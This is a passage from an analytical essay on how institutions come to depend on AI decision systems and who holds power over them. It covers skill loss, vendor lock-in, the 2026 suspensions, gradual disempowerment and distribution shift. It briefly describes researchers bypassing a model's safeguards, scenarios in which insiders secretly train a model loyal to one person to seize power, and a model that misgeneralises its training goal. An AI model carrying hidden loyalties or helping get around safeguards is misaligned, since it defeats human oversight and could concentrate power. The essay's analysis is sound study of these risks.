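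The size of the loss is much less certain. An earlier version of the research, quoted in the blog post *COBOL and Our Government* (2021), put it at $181 billion. COBOL states also leaned Democratic and were more cautious about the virus, which would have reduced spending anyway. Navarrete adjusts for this using each state's vote in 2016, but one election result can't capture every difference between states. The share of payments more than 70 days late rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in others. That looks small beside the fall in spending, though it leaves out shorter delays and people who gave up applying. Navarrete also uses COBOL as a sign of an old system, including clumsy websites, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the shortage of programmers.

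COBOL programs follow written rules, so a programmer with enough time can read them and find out what they do. A learned system would have been easier to change in some ways, since engineers could have retrained it without rewriting millions of lines of code. But it would have had no past claims from self-employed people to learn from, so someone who understood the new law would first have had to decide many of these claims by hand.

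Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads that is known only by this code name, is a more extreme case. The government made it in the 1980s and then stopped. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads, decided to make it again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left.

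Staff rebuilt the process from the available records. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, citing an article in a Los Alamos laboratory journal, explains that the new Fogbank was purer than the old, and that the warheads needed the impurity. The records evidently didn't include this requirement. Engineers had to change the process so that the product was as impure as before. By then the problems had delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year and cost $69 million, including $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its technicians on standby.

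In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the nuclear agency denied having forgotten the recipe but admitted that losing experienced staff had made the job harder. GAO also blamed bad management. The new plant opened about a year late, the agency had used an existing pilot plant less than planned, and it had dropped work on a substitute material because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before. The Center takes GAO's report as evidence that poor planning mattered at least as much as missing expertise.

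The Fogbank engineers recovered the lost skill by experiment, but they had national laboratories to help them and old warheads still in service while they worked. The benefits agency's claimants can wait only one month, so an engineering team that needed a year to rediscover why its predecessors had done something odd would be far too late for them.

### Could AI do the upkeep?

Almost every step of the upkeep cycle is done at a computer, and AI has become good at much of this work. Retraining on a schedule doesn't need AI, since an ordinary program can start it every month. Writing and repairing the glue code is the most obvious task in which AI could replace scarce engineers.

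AI companies already use their own models this way. Rohde notes that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported that AI wrote about 90% of the code for its programming tool, Claude Code. That figure comes from the company that sells the tool, and it covers only the writing of code. People may still have chosen what to build, reviewed the results and found the cause when something broke, which are all part of upkeep. Claude Code is also a recent program whose makers are still available, which makes it very different from the Wisconsin case, with its 50 years of amendments.

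Independent evidence was less favourable. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, which Rohde summarises, experienced programmers worked on large projects they knew well. They took 19% longer with AI tools than without, but believed the tools had made them faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said it overlooked the need to keep new code working with older versions and lacked their unwritten knowledge of the projects. The trial used tools from early 2025, and AI has improved so much at programming since that the slowdown may well have disappeared. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to prefer measurements to impressions, including those of agencies that say AI has made their upkeep easy.

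Old government software would be a good test of whether AI can do this upkeep. Today's AI could have read all 8.6 million lines of Wisconsin's benefits software in 2020 without the state having to bring back a retired programmer. If engineers had used AI to translate the program into a modern language, they could have checked the result by running both versions on ten years of past claims and investigating every difference. This check wouldn't have helped with the new rules for the self-employed, because the old program had never processed such a claim. Someone who knew the law would still have had to work out the right answers. AI would probably have eased the shortage of COBOL programmers and made the shortage of people who understood the benefits more noticeable. A trial on a real state system would be better evidence than this reasoning.

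Labels raise the same difficulty. The benefits agency could have a second AI decide its sample of 2,000 claims at almost no cost. But if the second AI resembles the first, they may agree because they make the same mistakes, and the agency would mistake their agreement for accuracy. This matters less when the right answer can be observed directly, as when a hospital counts its occupied beds, but people have to find out whether a claimant was really living with a partner. An AI might do most of the labelling and leave the doubtful claims to caseworkers, but the agency would still need to check some of the seemingly easy ones for mistakes.

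AI has one large advantage over human experts because engineers can copy it. Fogbank's makers retired and took their experience with them. An AI maintainer could record every change and the reason for it, and a copy could carry on from those records the next day. (Some writers go much further and argue that AI-run institutions could last for millions of years.) Such records would have helped a great deal with COBOL, but they would have helped with Fogbank only if someone had known that the impurity was worth recording. And if the AI maintainer runs on a hosted model, its supplier can retire it, much as an expert can leave, and the agency will have to find out whether the replacement handles the system equally well.

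### Who would repair the repairer?

In Forster's story, the apparatus that mended the Machine also broke down. An AI that maintains other AI also needs fresh data, testing and a working connection to everything it repairs. If a third system maintained the second, the third would need upkeep too.

This objection is weaker than it looks. Two AI systems could repair each other indefinitely, as doctors treat other doctors, provided that they didn't both break at once and that each could tell when the other had gone wrong. The first condition fails if the benefits software and its repair tool run on the same hosted model, because a single outage stops both.

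Handing upkeep to AI can reduce the number of people who know how to repair these systems. Suppose 200 agencies each employ five engineers to maintain their systems, then all switch to one AI repair service that employs 40. Upkeep becomes cheaper and, on most days, is probably better. But the 1,000 engineers who knew how to repair the agencies' systems have been replaced by 40 who know how to repair the AI service and may never have worked on a benefits system.

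Rohde argues that such a loss can go unnoticed for years. AI produces work that looks as good as an expert's, he says, so managers conclude that they need fewer experts and hire fewer beginners. Fewer people then learn by fixing small faults, and the shortage shows only when something unusual breaks. His paper is a conceptual argument based on other people's findings, and it doesn't establish how often this happens. The same loss can also happen without AI, as the Fogbank case shows. Still, the process he describes could affect engineers as well as the caseworkers whose skills fade while software decides their claims.

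Engineers don't need to understand every line of a repair made by an AI, but somebody has to know what the whole system is supposed to do, and for whom. A repair may solve the immediate problem and pass the local tests while breaking something elsewhere, such as an audit record that another office needs. In a learned system with entangled inputs and undeclared users, the damage can be almost anywhere. Optimists can reply that hardly any programmers read the machine code that compilers write for them, and this has caused little harm. But compilers translate according to published rules, so many people can check the result.

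The premise that few people can do the work will probably get weaker for routine upkeep as AI improves. It is stronger for new situations, where no past answers exist and someone has to decide what a right answer would be. Good upkeep doesn't make the benefits agency less dependent on the system, because replacing its caseworkers would still take six months. After ten years of maintenance by AI, the agency might also have no engineers who had ever repaired the system without AI's help.

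## What power do the people who maintain the systems gain?

If only a few people can keep an AI decision system working, they can ask for something in return. How much depends on how soon the institution would run into trouble without them and on who can overrule them.

### Four kinds of maintainer

The benefits agency's own engineers have less leverage in a strike than train drivers, who can stop the trains that morning. A learned system keeps deciding claims after its engineers walk out, and it may be months before model decay or a broken data feed does visible damage. Engineers get more power from their access to the system. One of them could change the fraud cut-off for a single district, and only a handful of colleagues would be able to notice.

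The model's developer decides what the model refuses to do, what customers may use it for and when to retire it. Each decision can affect every customer at once. The hosting company runs the computers and could stop the service within minutes. A customer who has a dispute with one host can sometimes rent the same model from another. Anthropic, for example, offers its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly.

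The state does not maintain the systems, but it has legal authority over everyone who does. It can order a developer to withdraw a model, or forbid its own contractors to use one. If the benefits agency is in Europe and uses a model developed in California, officials in Washington can stop the agency's software without consulting anyone in the agency's country.

### How lock-in becomes bargaining power

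Suppose a supplier charges the agency 10 million a year for its system. A rival offers an equally good one for 8 million a year, but moving to it would cost a one-time 30 million, because engineers would have to rebuild the data feeds, choose new cut-offs and retest everything. Over five years, staying costs 50 million and moving costs 70 million (five payments of 8 million, plus the 30 million), so the agency stays. The supplier could raise its price to 14 million a year before moving became cheaper.

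This ceiling is the rival's yearly price plus the switching cost divided by the number of years the agency plans for. It moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Highest yearly price the agency will accept |
|---|---|
| Switching costs 30 million, five-year plan | 14 million |
| Switching costs 30 million, ten-year plan | 11 million |
| Rival pays 10 million of the 30 million, five-year plan | 12 million |
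| Switching costs only 5 million, five-year plan | 9 million |

In the last row the ceiling is below the current price, so the supplier would have to charge less to keep the customer.

Suppliers won't always charge the maximum, because they have to guess what switching would cost the customer, and a steep increase may scare off new customers. An agency that foresees being locked in can demand a discount before it signs. But a supplier can use its advantage without raising prices, by repairing faults more slowly or retiring a cheap model.

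In June 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would withdraw GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 from its service for software developers. Programs that still called these models after 11 December would get an error, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), and versions that customers had tuned would stop working the same day. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input text and 2.5 times as much for output text. The price increase is weak evidence of exploitation, because the replacement is more capable and OpenAI also sells a smaller model that costs less than GPT-5 mini did.

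The 14 million ceiling holds only if the old system keeps running while the agency moves to another. If the agency depends on the system and the supplier can end service immediately, the agency will weigh the price against claimants losing their homes. It might then pay far more than 14 million, so the notice period in its contract may matter more than the price.

### Suspensions and threats in 2026

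On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on computer security. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. The government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

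Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic says its own tests found that several weaker models could do the same. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable returned the next day with a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

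Customers lost access to Anthropic's Fable model for 19 days. *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, a TechRadar article by a director at Origina, claimed that many organisations had lost a "business-critical capability", but gave no examples. Fable had been on sale for only three days before that, so hardly anyone can have dismissed staff or dismantled a procedure because of it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

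Anthropic itself felt more pressure. It promised the government early access to new models, staff to work beside official testers, and a share of its computing power for government research. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the risk of the government switching its models off again could obstruct the sale.

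Cursor is a programming tool that offers models from several companies. SpaceX bought it in August 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI, one of its suppliers, announced that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November and would provide no new ones in the meantime. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The agreement with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

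OpenAI never carried out the threat. When the deadline came, it extended access without setting a new date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. The tool, now called Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained its newest ones, with stronger protections on how customers may use them. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) notes that even under the original plan, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the tool by paying OpenAI directly. OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports speculation that it wanted the revenue before its own share sale.

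Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, and the two later disagreed over what the military could do with Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In March 2026 the defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed him to bar its products from the department's contracts.

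The courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, the majority accepted evidence of two incidents. In one, researchers at a government agency put questions to Claude and it wouldn't answer them. In the other, Anthropic complained that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

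The majority also held that a supplier can be a risk under this law without hostile intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) suggests that the government could therefore use the law against other American firms whose restrictions hinder it. Anthropic's challenge to the ruling was still undecided in mid-November.

The department's deadline for ending all its dealings with Anthropic was 30 September, nearly seven months after the designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The deadline doesn't measure how long removal takes, but it suggests that even a customer who considers a supplier dangerous may be unable to drop it quickly.

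### The cost of switching a system off

Dependence also makes it harder to stop a system for safety reasons. Suppose the benefits agency learns that its software wrongly refuses 3% of the claims it decides, which is 2,850 a month. Switching it off would prevent those refusals but leave 95,000 claims a month undecided. The agency will probably keep the faulty software running while engineers try to fix it, and it may be right to. An agency that can bring back its caseworkers within two weeks has a much easier choice.

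Governments would face the same problem with a model that turned out to be dangerous. In June 2026 US officials could get Fable switched off within hours with little harm to the public, because nobody depended on it. If hospitals and benefits offices had relied on it for five years, officials would have had to weigh the possible danger of leaving it on against the certain harm of switching it off. They might have waited for stronger evidence, and a developer who wanted to avoid an inspection could have taken advantage of the delay.

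*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that handing decisions to AI need not take power away from people, who may still have the right to decide, other ways to do the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. But the legal right to switch a system off is worth much less when there is no other way to do the work.

### Why rulers have needed many people

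Maintainers' bargaining power over a customer is part of a larger question about who can influence a government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Elections are the visible form of control, but governments also need people to pay taxes, work in offices and serve as soldiers and police, and they lose those people's cooperation if they treat them too badly. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. The paper traces public education and wider political rights partly to governments' need for cooperation.

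AI could remove citizens' leverage over their government. If AI produces most of a country's income, the government can tax the firms that own it and has less reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. If software does the work of police and soldiers, fewer people can refuse an order, and the state may be able to detect a protest before it grows. If software also drafts and interprets laws, citizens may no longer understand the rules they live under. This could happen without anyone planning it, since each government can adopt AI because it is cheaper or because rival states have it.

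Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Their governments can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal, and people who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics.

The comparison only partly supports the argument. Norway has great oil wealth and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. Rulers also haven't always listened to the people they needed. The Soviet Union needed millions of workers and soldiers but gave them little say.

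Pensioners are a more interesting counterexample. Most no longer work and are too old for military service, yet political parties compete hard for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those votes count only because officials, judges and police officers would enforce the result of an election. That seems right, and it suggests that who staffs the state matters more than who pays for it.

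The invented benefits agency shows how a smaller staff could weaken this check. Suppose a minister secretly wants the agency to refuse more claims from a region that votes for the opposition. Before the agency had its software, the minister would have needed the caseworkers to cooperate. If each of the 1,000 had an independent 1% chance of telling a journalist, a leak would be almost certain. With 50 caseworkers, the chance of a leak would be about 40%. If the change required only five engineers, it would be about 5%.

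But software can leave better evidence than a quiet instruction to caseworkers, which might never be put in writing. An auditor with access to the system could find a changed cut-off in minutes, so to hide it the minister would also have to keep auditors out.

### Could insiders take power?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that needs no conspiracy, whereas *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, describes a deliberate seizure of power. Coups have usually needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a head of government or a few people at an AI company might seize power without such helpers.

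Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could insist on AI systems that obey them personally, even when their orders are illegal. Someone at a developer could secretly train a model to serve a particular person, and armies and ministries might then adopt it without knowing. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup or break into military computers.

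These scenarios require AI that can replace people across much of the state, not just software that decides benefit claims. But they show why it matters where a maintainer works. An engineer at the agency can cheat one region by changing a cut-off, while an employee of the developer who hides a loyalty in a model could affect every institution that uses it.

### Would maintainers restrain rulers?

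In a heavily automated state, maintainers might be among the last people whose refusal still mattered. Anthropic's insistence on limits to surveillance and autonomous weapons resembles an officer's refusal to carry out an order. But the government could look for another supplier, so one company's refusal restrains it only if rival companies refuse too.

It is also debatable whether a company should have such a veto. Voters can remove a government but not the management of an AI firm, and commanders have good reason to avoid software whose maker may object during an operation. But "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit if the government can change the law, and a supplier may see misuse that the public cannot.

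Maintainers can limit what a ruler does if many of them can each refuse to take part in an abuse, but a few who can change a system without anyone noticing have some of the ruler's power themselves. Engineers and developers often have both kinds of power, and the combination is worse when maintenance is concentrated in fewer people. If 40 people at one repair service replace the 1,000 engineers of 200 agencies, far fewer people can object to a bad order, and each of the 40 may be able to alter every agency's system.

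A small group of maintainers is therefore a poor substitute for thousands of officials. It could still restrain a government if its members worked for separate employers and could inspect one another's changes. A group that reports to one person and works in secret is more likely to be a danger.

### Competition, open models and the law

Competition protected Cursor fairly well from the loss of OpenAI's models, because the tool already worked with several models. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI served only 5% of its customers, and that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in the tool. An agency that has fitted its data feeds and cut-offs to a single model would have to pay the 30 million before it could switch.

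Rival suppliers are also less useful when one government has authority over them all, and American companies supply most of the models that businesses rent. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit a new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

Open-weight models protect an agency better against withdrawal, because their developers publish the numbers that make the models work. The agency can keep a copy on its own computers, where no supplier can switch it off, but it still has to find hardware and engineers.

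A government can still forbid institutions under its authority to use an open model. The coding platform Cursor built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It has since told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it will look into phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The committees want to ban such models from federal computer systems and contracts, although they believe the United States has no open model that matches them on price and performance. An American agency that chose a Chinese model to stop depending on its supplier could have to switch again.

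Legal duties can restrain both suppliers and governments, but they may work too slowly for a dependent institution. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest in their contract, while the benefits agency needs six months to replace its caseworkers. The California court protected Anthropic from one of the two designations, but it ruled almost six months after the government acted. Courts can issue temporary orders faster than that. If the agency had to wait as long for a favorable ruling without a temporary order, its claimants would run out of savings five months before the ruling came.

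## Why do AI systems fail on situations absent from their training data?

The argument's third premise is that AI decision systems fail on unfamiliar situations. This is partly because training rewards a system for doing well on common cases, with little penalty for errors on rare ones.

### What training minimises

Engineers train a system by adjusting it until its mistakes on past cases cost as little as possible on average. A *loss function*, written ℓ, puts a number on each mistake, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Let x be what the system sees of a claim, y the right answer, and h the rule that turns x into a decision. P is the *distribution* of past claims, meaning how often each combination of x and y occurs. The expected loss is then

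R_P(h) = E_P( ℓ(h(x), y) )

where E_P means the average over claims drawn from P. Training searches for a rule that makes this number small. New claims come from another distribution, Q, so claimants experience a different number:

R_Q(h) = E_Q( ℓ(h(x), y) )

If new cases resemble the past cases used to train and test a system, a low error rate on the past cases means a low error rate on the new ones. If they differ, it may mean very little. Suppose 99% of a benefits agency's past claims came from people with steady pay and 1% from people with irregular incomes, and its software got 2% of the first group and 30% of the second wrong. The average error rate was 2.28%. If an epidemic raises the share of claims from people with irregular incomes to 40%, the same software's error rate rises to 13.2%.

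Training aimed to lower the software's average error rate, and mistakes on irregular incomes added little to that average. Eliminating all of them would have lowered it by 0.3 percentage points, less than cutting the error rate on steady-pay claims from 2% to 1.6%.

AI systems are trained to perform well on average across their training data. Situations absent from that data don't affect the average, so the data can't determine what the system should do in them. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and then finds a vase there. Nothing in its training data shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral.

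He also describes an experiment with a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. The software learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the software jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall, because going right had earned the same score in training as getting the coin. Benefits software could make the same kind of mistake if it treated a missing letter from an employer as a sign of fraud. That might work well until thousands of employers closed and could no longer write the letters.

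### Inputs, outcomes and the relation between them

Researchers divide distribution shift into types according to which part of P has changed.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of input is | The chance of each outcome for a given input | A visa office that mostly handled students starts to receive many farm workers |
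| Label shift | How common each outcome is | What the inputs look like for a given outcome | During an epidemic, flu patients rise from 5% to 30% of a public hospital's emergencies, with the usual symptoms |
| Concept shift | The chance of each outcome for a given input | How common each kind of input is | Parliament raises the savings limit for housing benefit, so a claim that was invalid last year is now valid |

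*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between covariate and label shift subtle. The difference partly depends on which variable causes the other. Flu causes fever, so when flu becomes more common, a patient with a fever is more likely to have flu. Hospital software trained on data from ordinary months will underestimate that likelihood.

Concept shift can occur without a new law. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes much of it to information missing from the records. For example, if a claim form doesn't ask whether the employer has closed, a sudden loss of income followed by small cash deposits may usually indicate undeclared work when the economy is strong, but odd jobs after a layoff when it is weak. The likely explanation changes even though the recorded facts are the same. Photographs have this problem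 less often because the correct label for a picture of a cat doesn't change from year to year.

Governments mostly keep their records in tables. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 86,000 model configurations on five sets of such records and found that concept shift was the most prevalent kind of distribution shift. Five data sets are too few to establish how common it is across government. The finding still matters because most earlier benchmarks concentrated on covariate shift, which is easier to handle, and methods that work for one kind may fail for another.

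Real changes also mix types of shift. Tasche (2026) reports in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that critics consider the assumptions of pure covariate shift and pure label shift insufficient for common tasks, and that some newer theories deal with one shift following the other.

### A fraud check in a recession

The benefits agency has a fraud check that holds suspicious claims until a caseworker reviews them. A recession triples the number of claims. Most of the new claimants are honest people who have lost their jobs, so fraud falls from 2% of claims to 1%. Many of these new claimants have irregular incomes, which looked suspicious in the training data.

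| | Normal month | Recession month |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Honest claims | 98,000 | 297,000 |
| Share of fraud caught | 90% | 90% |
| Share of honest claims flagged | 1% | 8% |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 2,700 |
| False flags | 980 | 23,760 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 65% | 10% |

The extra volume alone would have left 65% of flags correct. If fraud had also become rarer but the check had still flagged only 1% of honest claims, it would have produced 2,970 false flags, and 48% of flags would have been correct. The share of correct flags fell below that because honest claimants now resemble the fraudsters of earlier years.

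Several numbers that a manager might watch look fine. The check still catches 90% of fraud, and it catches 900 more fraudulent claims than before. Its overall accuracy falls only from 98.8% to 92%. (A check that never flagged anyone would score 99% in the recession, so accuracy is a poor measure here.)

The 50 remaining caseworkers can handle 5,000 claims a month. That is enough for the normal 2,780 flags, but 26,460 flags would take them more than five months, even if they did nothing else and no new flags arrived. Claimants can manage for only one month, so many honest people would wait longer than the tolerable outage even though the software never went down.

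The agency can see the jump in flags but could easily misread it. A standard correction estimates the amount of fraud from the number of flags by assuming label shift, which here means that the check still flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 1% of honest ones. Because the check flagged 8.8% of all claims, the correction would put fraud at about 8.8% of claims also. Officials would conclude that fraud's share of claims had more than quadrupled when it had halved, and they might make the check stricter.

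### How much error can theory rule out?

Theorists have tried to limit how much worse a system can get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for yes-or-no decisions. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + s + λ

Here R_Q(h) is the error rate on new claims and R_P(h) the error rate on old ones.

The term d(P, Q) measures how much the old and new claims differ in ways that affect the type of rule the engineers are using. Any two such rules disagree on some fraction of the old claims and some fraction of the new ones, and d is twice the largest gap between those fractions for any pair of rules. Engineers can roughly estimate d without knowing the right answers by training a second program to tell old claims from new ones. If it does no better than guessing, the two sets are similar.

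The term s allows for the fact that engineers have only a sample of claims:

s = 4 √( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

Here m is the number of claims sampled from each period, and v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the rules are. More flexible rules need more data.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on the old and new data that any single rule of this type could achieve. If λ is large, no rule of this type works well for both periods, and the system can't learn what it needs from the old data.

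The proof compares the agency's rule with the single rule that does best overall. On a new claim, the agency's rule can be wrong only if the best rule is also wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on new claims at most ½ d more often than on old ones. On old claims, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding up how often these errors and disagreements can occur gives the bound.

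If the error on old claims is 1%, half of d is 20%, λ is 3%, and s is small enough to ignore, the error on new claims could be as low as 2% or as high as 24%. It can't be below 2% because, for any rule of this type, the errors on old and new claims add up to at least 3%. The bound gives the maximum error on new claims but doesn't predict the actual error.

The ceiling is also often too high to be useful. In their experiment, Ben-David and colleagues used a simple rule with 1,600 inputs, for which v is 1,601, and they acknowledge that they had too little data for meaningful numbers. With the same rule, 100,000 claims from each period and δ set at 5%, s would be about 2.5, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Getting s down to 0.1 would take about 98 million claims from each period.

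Their measure of distance was still useful. They trained programs to tell favourable Amazon reviews from unfavourable ones, using reviews of products such as books and kitchen goods, then tested them on clothing reviews. Programs trained on reviews more distant from the clothing reviews made more errors. An agency could use the distance as a warning that the claims have changed.

The warning fails completely when only the law changes. New claims then look exactly like old ones, so d is zero and the change affects only λ. Estimating λ requires correct answers for new claims, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone who had enough of those would not need to adapt an old system.

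The agency also cannot tell from the bound who will suffer from the errors. The bound covers only the average error, so nearly all the mistakes could fall on one small group, and it gives a false accusation the same weight as a missed fraud. It assumes that the new claims all come from one distribution, but the claims in a crisis may change every week.

Earlier measures of concept shift compare the right answers for the same kind of case before and after a change. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found that the formula can take any value if that kind of case never occurred before the change, because there is no earlier answer to compare. For example, the share of food-delivery couriers' claims that were fraudulent is undefined for the period before food delivery existed, because there were no such claims.

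One method pairs new cases with similar old ones and compares the outcomes. The resulting bound on the model's error adds a penalty for how far the inputs have moved and another for how much the paired outcomes differ. One test used 9,000 mutations of enzymes from 180 families, with a model trained on 60 families and tested on the others. The bound followed the real error closely, and most of the failure came from concept shift, meaning that similar inputs had different outcomes. The bound was much looser on a harder image-recognition task. Calculating it, like calculating λ, requires correct answers for some new cases, so a benefits agency couldn't use it at the start of a recession to predict how wrong its software will be.

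### Why tests on past data miss the problem

Before deployment, engineers usually train the system on some past records and test it on the rest. This *held-out test* reveals whether the system has just memorised its training cases. But the held-out records come from the same distribution as the training records, so the test estimates the system's average error on that distribution and gives no direct information about its error on a different one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) first tests a model that predicts employment on held-out census records, so that memorising can't explain a further drop in performance on a different population.

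If the benefits agency tested its fraud check on 20,000 normal claims, it would measure a false-flag rate of 1%, give or take about 0.14 percentage points. Testing a million normal claims would make that figure more precise but would still not reveal the 8%. Plaut describes software trained to detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays, which did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on held-out X-rays from the first.

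A better test is to train the system on data from older years and try it on the newest year. This includes real change, but only change that has already happened. Engineers can also report errors separately for people with irregular incomes, then recalculate the average error for a month with many more of them. That works if the records contain enough such people and their behaviour hasn't changed.

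Any set of records contains few crises. If a severe recession has a one-in-fifteen chance of starting in any year, there is about a 50% chance that none will start during the ten years a set of records covers. Even if the agency's records include 3.6 million claims from a recession, those claims all come from the same one. That recession may have closed restaurants, while the next one closes building firms. Adding older records brings in more crises, but also old laws, old forms and jobs that no longer exist.

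Sharma and Pursiainen make a similar argument about power grids and other infrastructure. They warn that an automated system may fail to act, repeat its earlier responses or behave erratically in conditions for which no adequate rules exist. They think crises will always involve surprise, however advanced AI becomes. They argue from the nature of crises and don't measure how often these failures occur. They may also be too pessimistic about recessions. Engineers could have foreseen the false flags by running a simulation with three times as many claims and many more honest people with irregular incomes. Simulations are less help with crises that nobody has imagined. Caseworkers may not have seen such a crisis either, but they can ring a claimant and ask what happened.

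### How a system can be confident and wrong

Many systems report a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a measure of certainty. A simple fraud model might compute

score = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 6u))

where u measures how much a person's income varies from month to month. A claimant with u = 0.5 gets a score of 12%, and one with u = 1 gets 73%. Suppose no past claimant had a value above 1. A waiter whose restaurant has just closed has u = 2, and the formula gives him 99.9%. The model is most certain about a claim unlike any in its training data, because the formula simply continues the pattern it learned. More complicated models don't always go wrong in this direction, but many produce their scores with a similar final step.

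Engineers call a fraud score *calibrated* if it matches the actual rate of fraud, so that 70% of the claims with a score of 70% turn out to be fraudulent. A score that is very well calibrated on past records may not stay calibrated when the mix of claims changes. If caseworkers learn in a normal month that a flag means a 65% chance of fraud, they will probably still believe it in a recession, even if the true figure has fallen to 10%.

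A middling score isn't a reliable warning either. A score of 50% could mean that the training data included many similar claims, half of them fraudulent, or that it included none and the formula happened to produce 50%. A caseworker should treat these two cases differently but can't tell from the score which one applies. Separate methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs have had mixed success.

### When decisions change the population

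A shift can come from outside the agency, as in a recession, or from the system's own decisions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe a bank that expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call predictions that affect the outcomes they predict *performative*.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasts defeat themselves because people react to them. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it produces.

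To apply this to a learned system, Perdomo and colleagues let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the population that results from using them. The error that matters, the *performative risk*, is

PR(θ) = E_D(θ)( ℓ(z; θ) )

where z is a case drawn from the population D(θ). The settings appear twice, because changing them changes both the decisions and the people about whom the agency makes them. Ordinary training treats the population as fixed.

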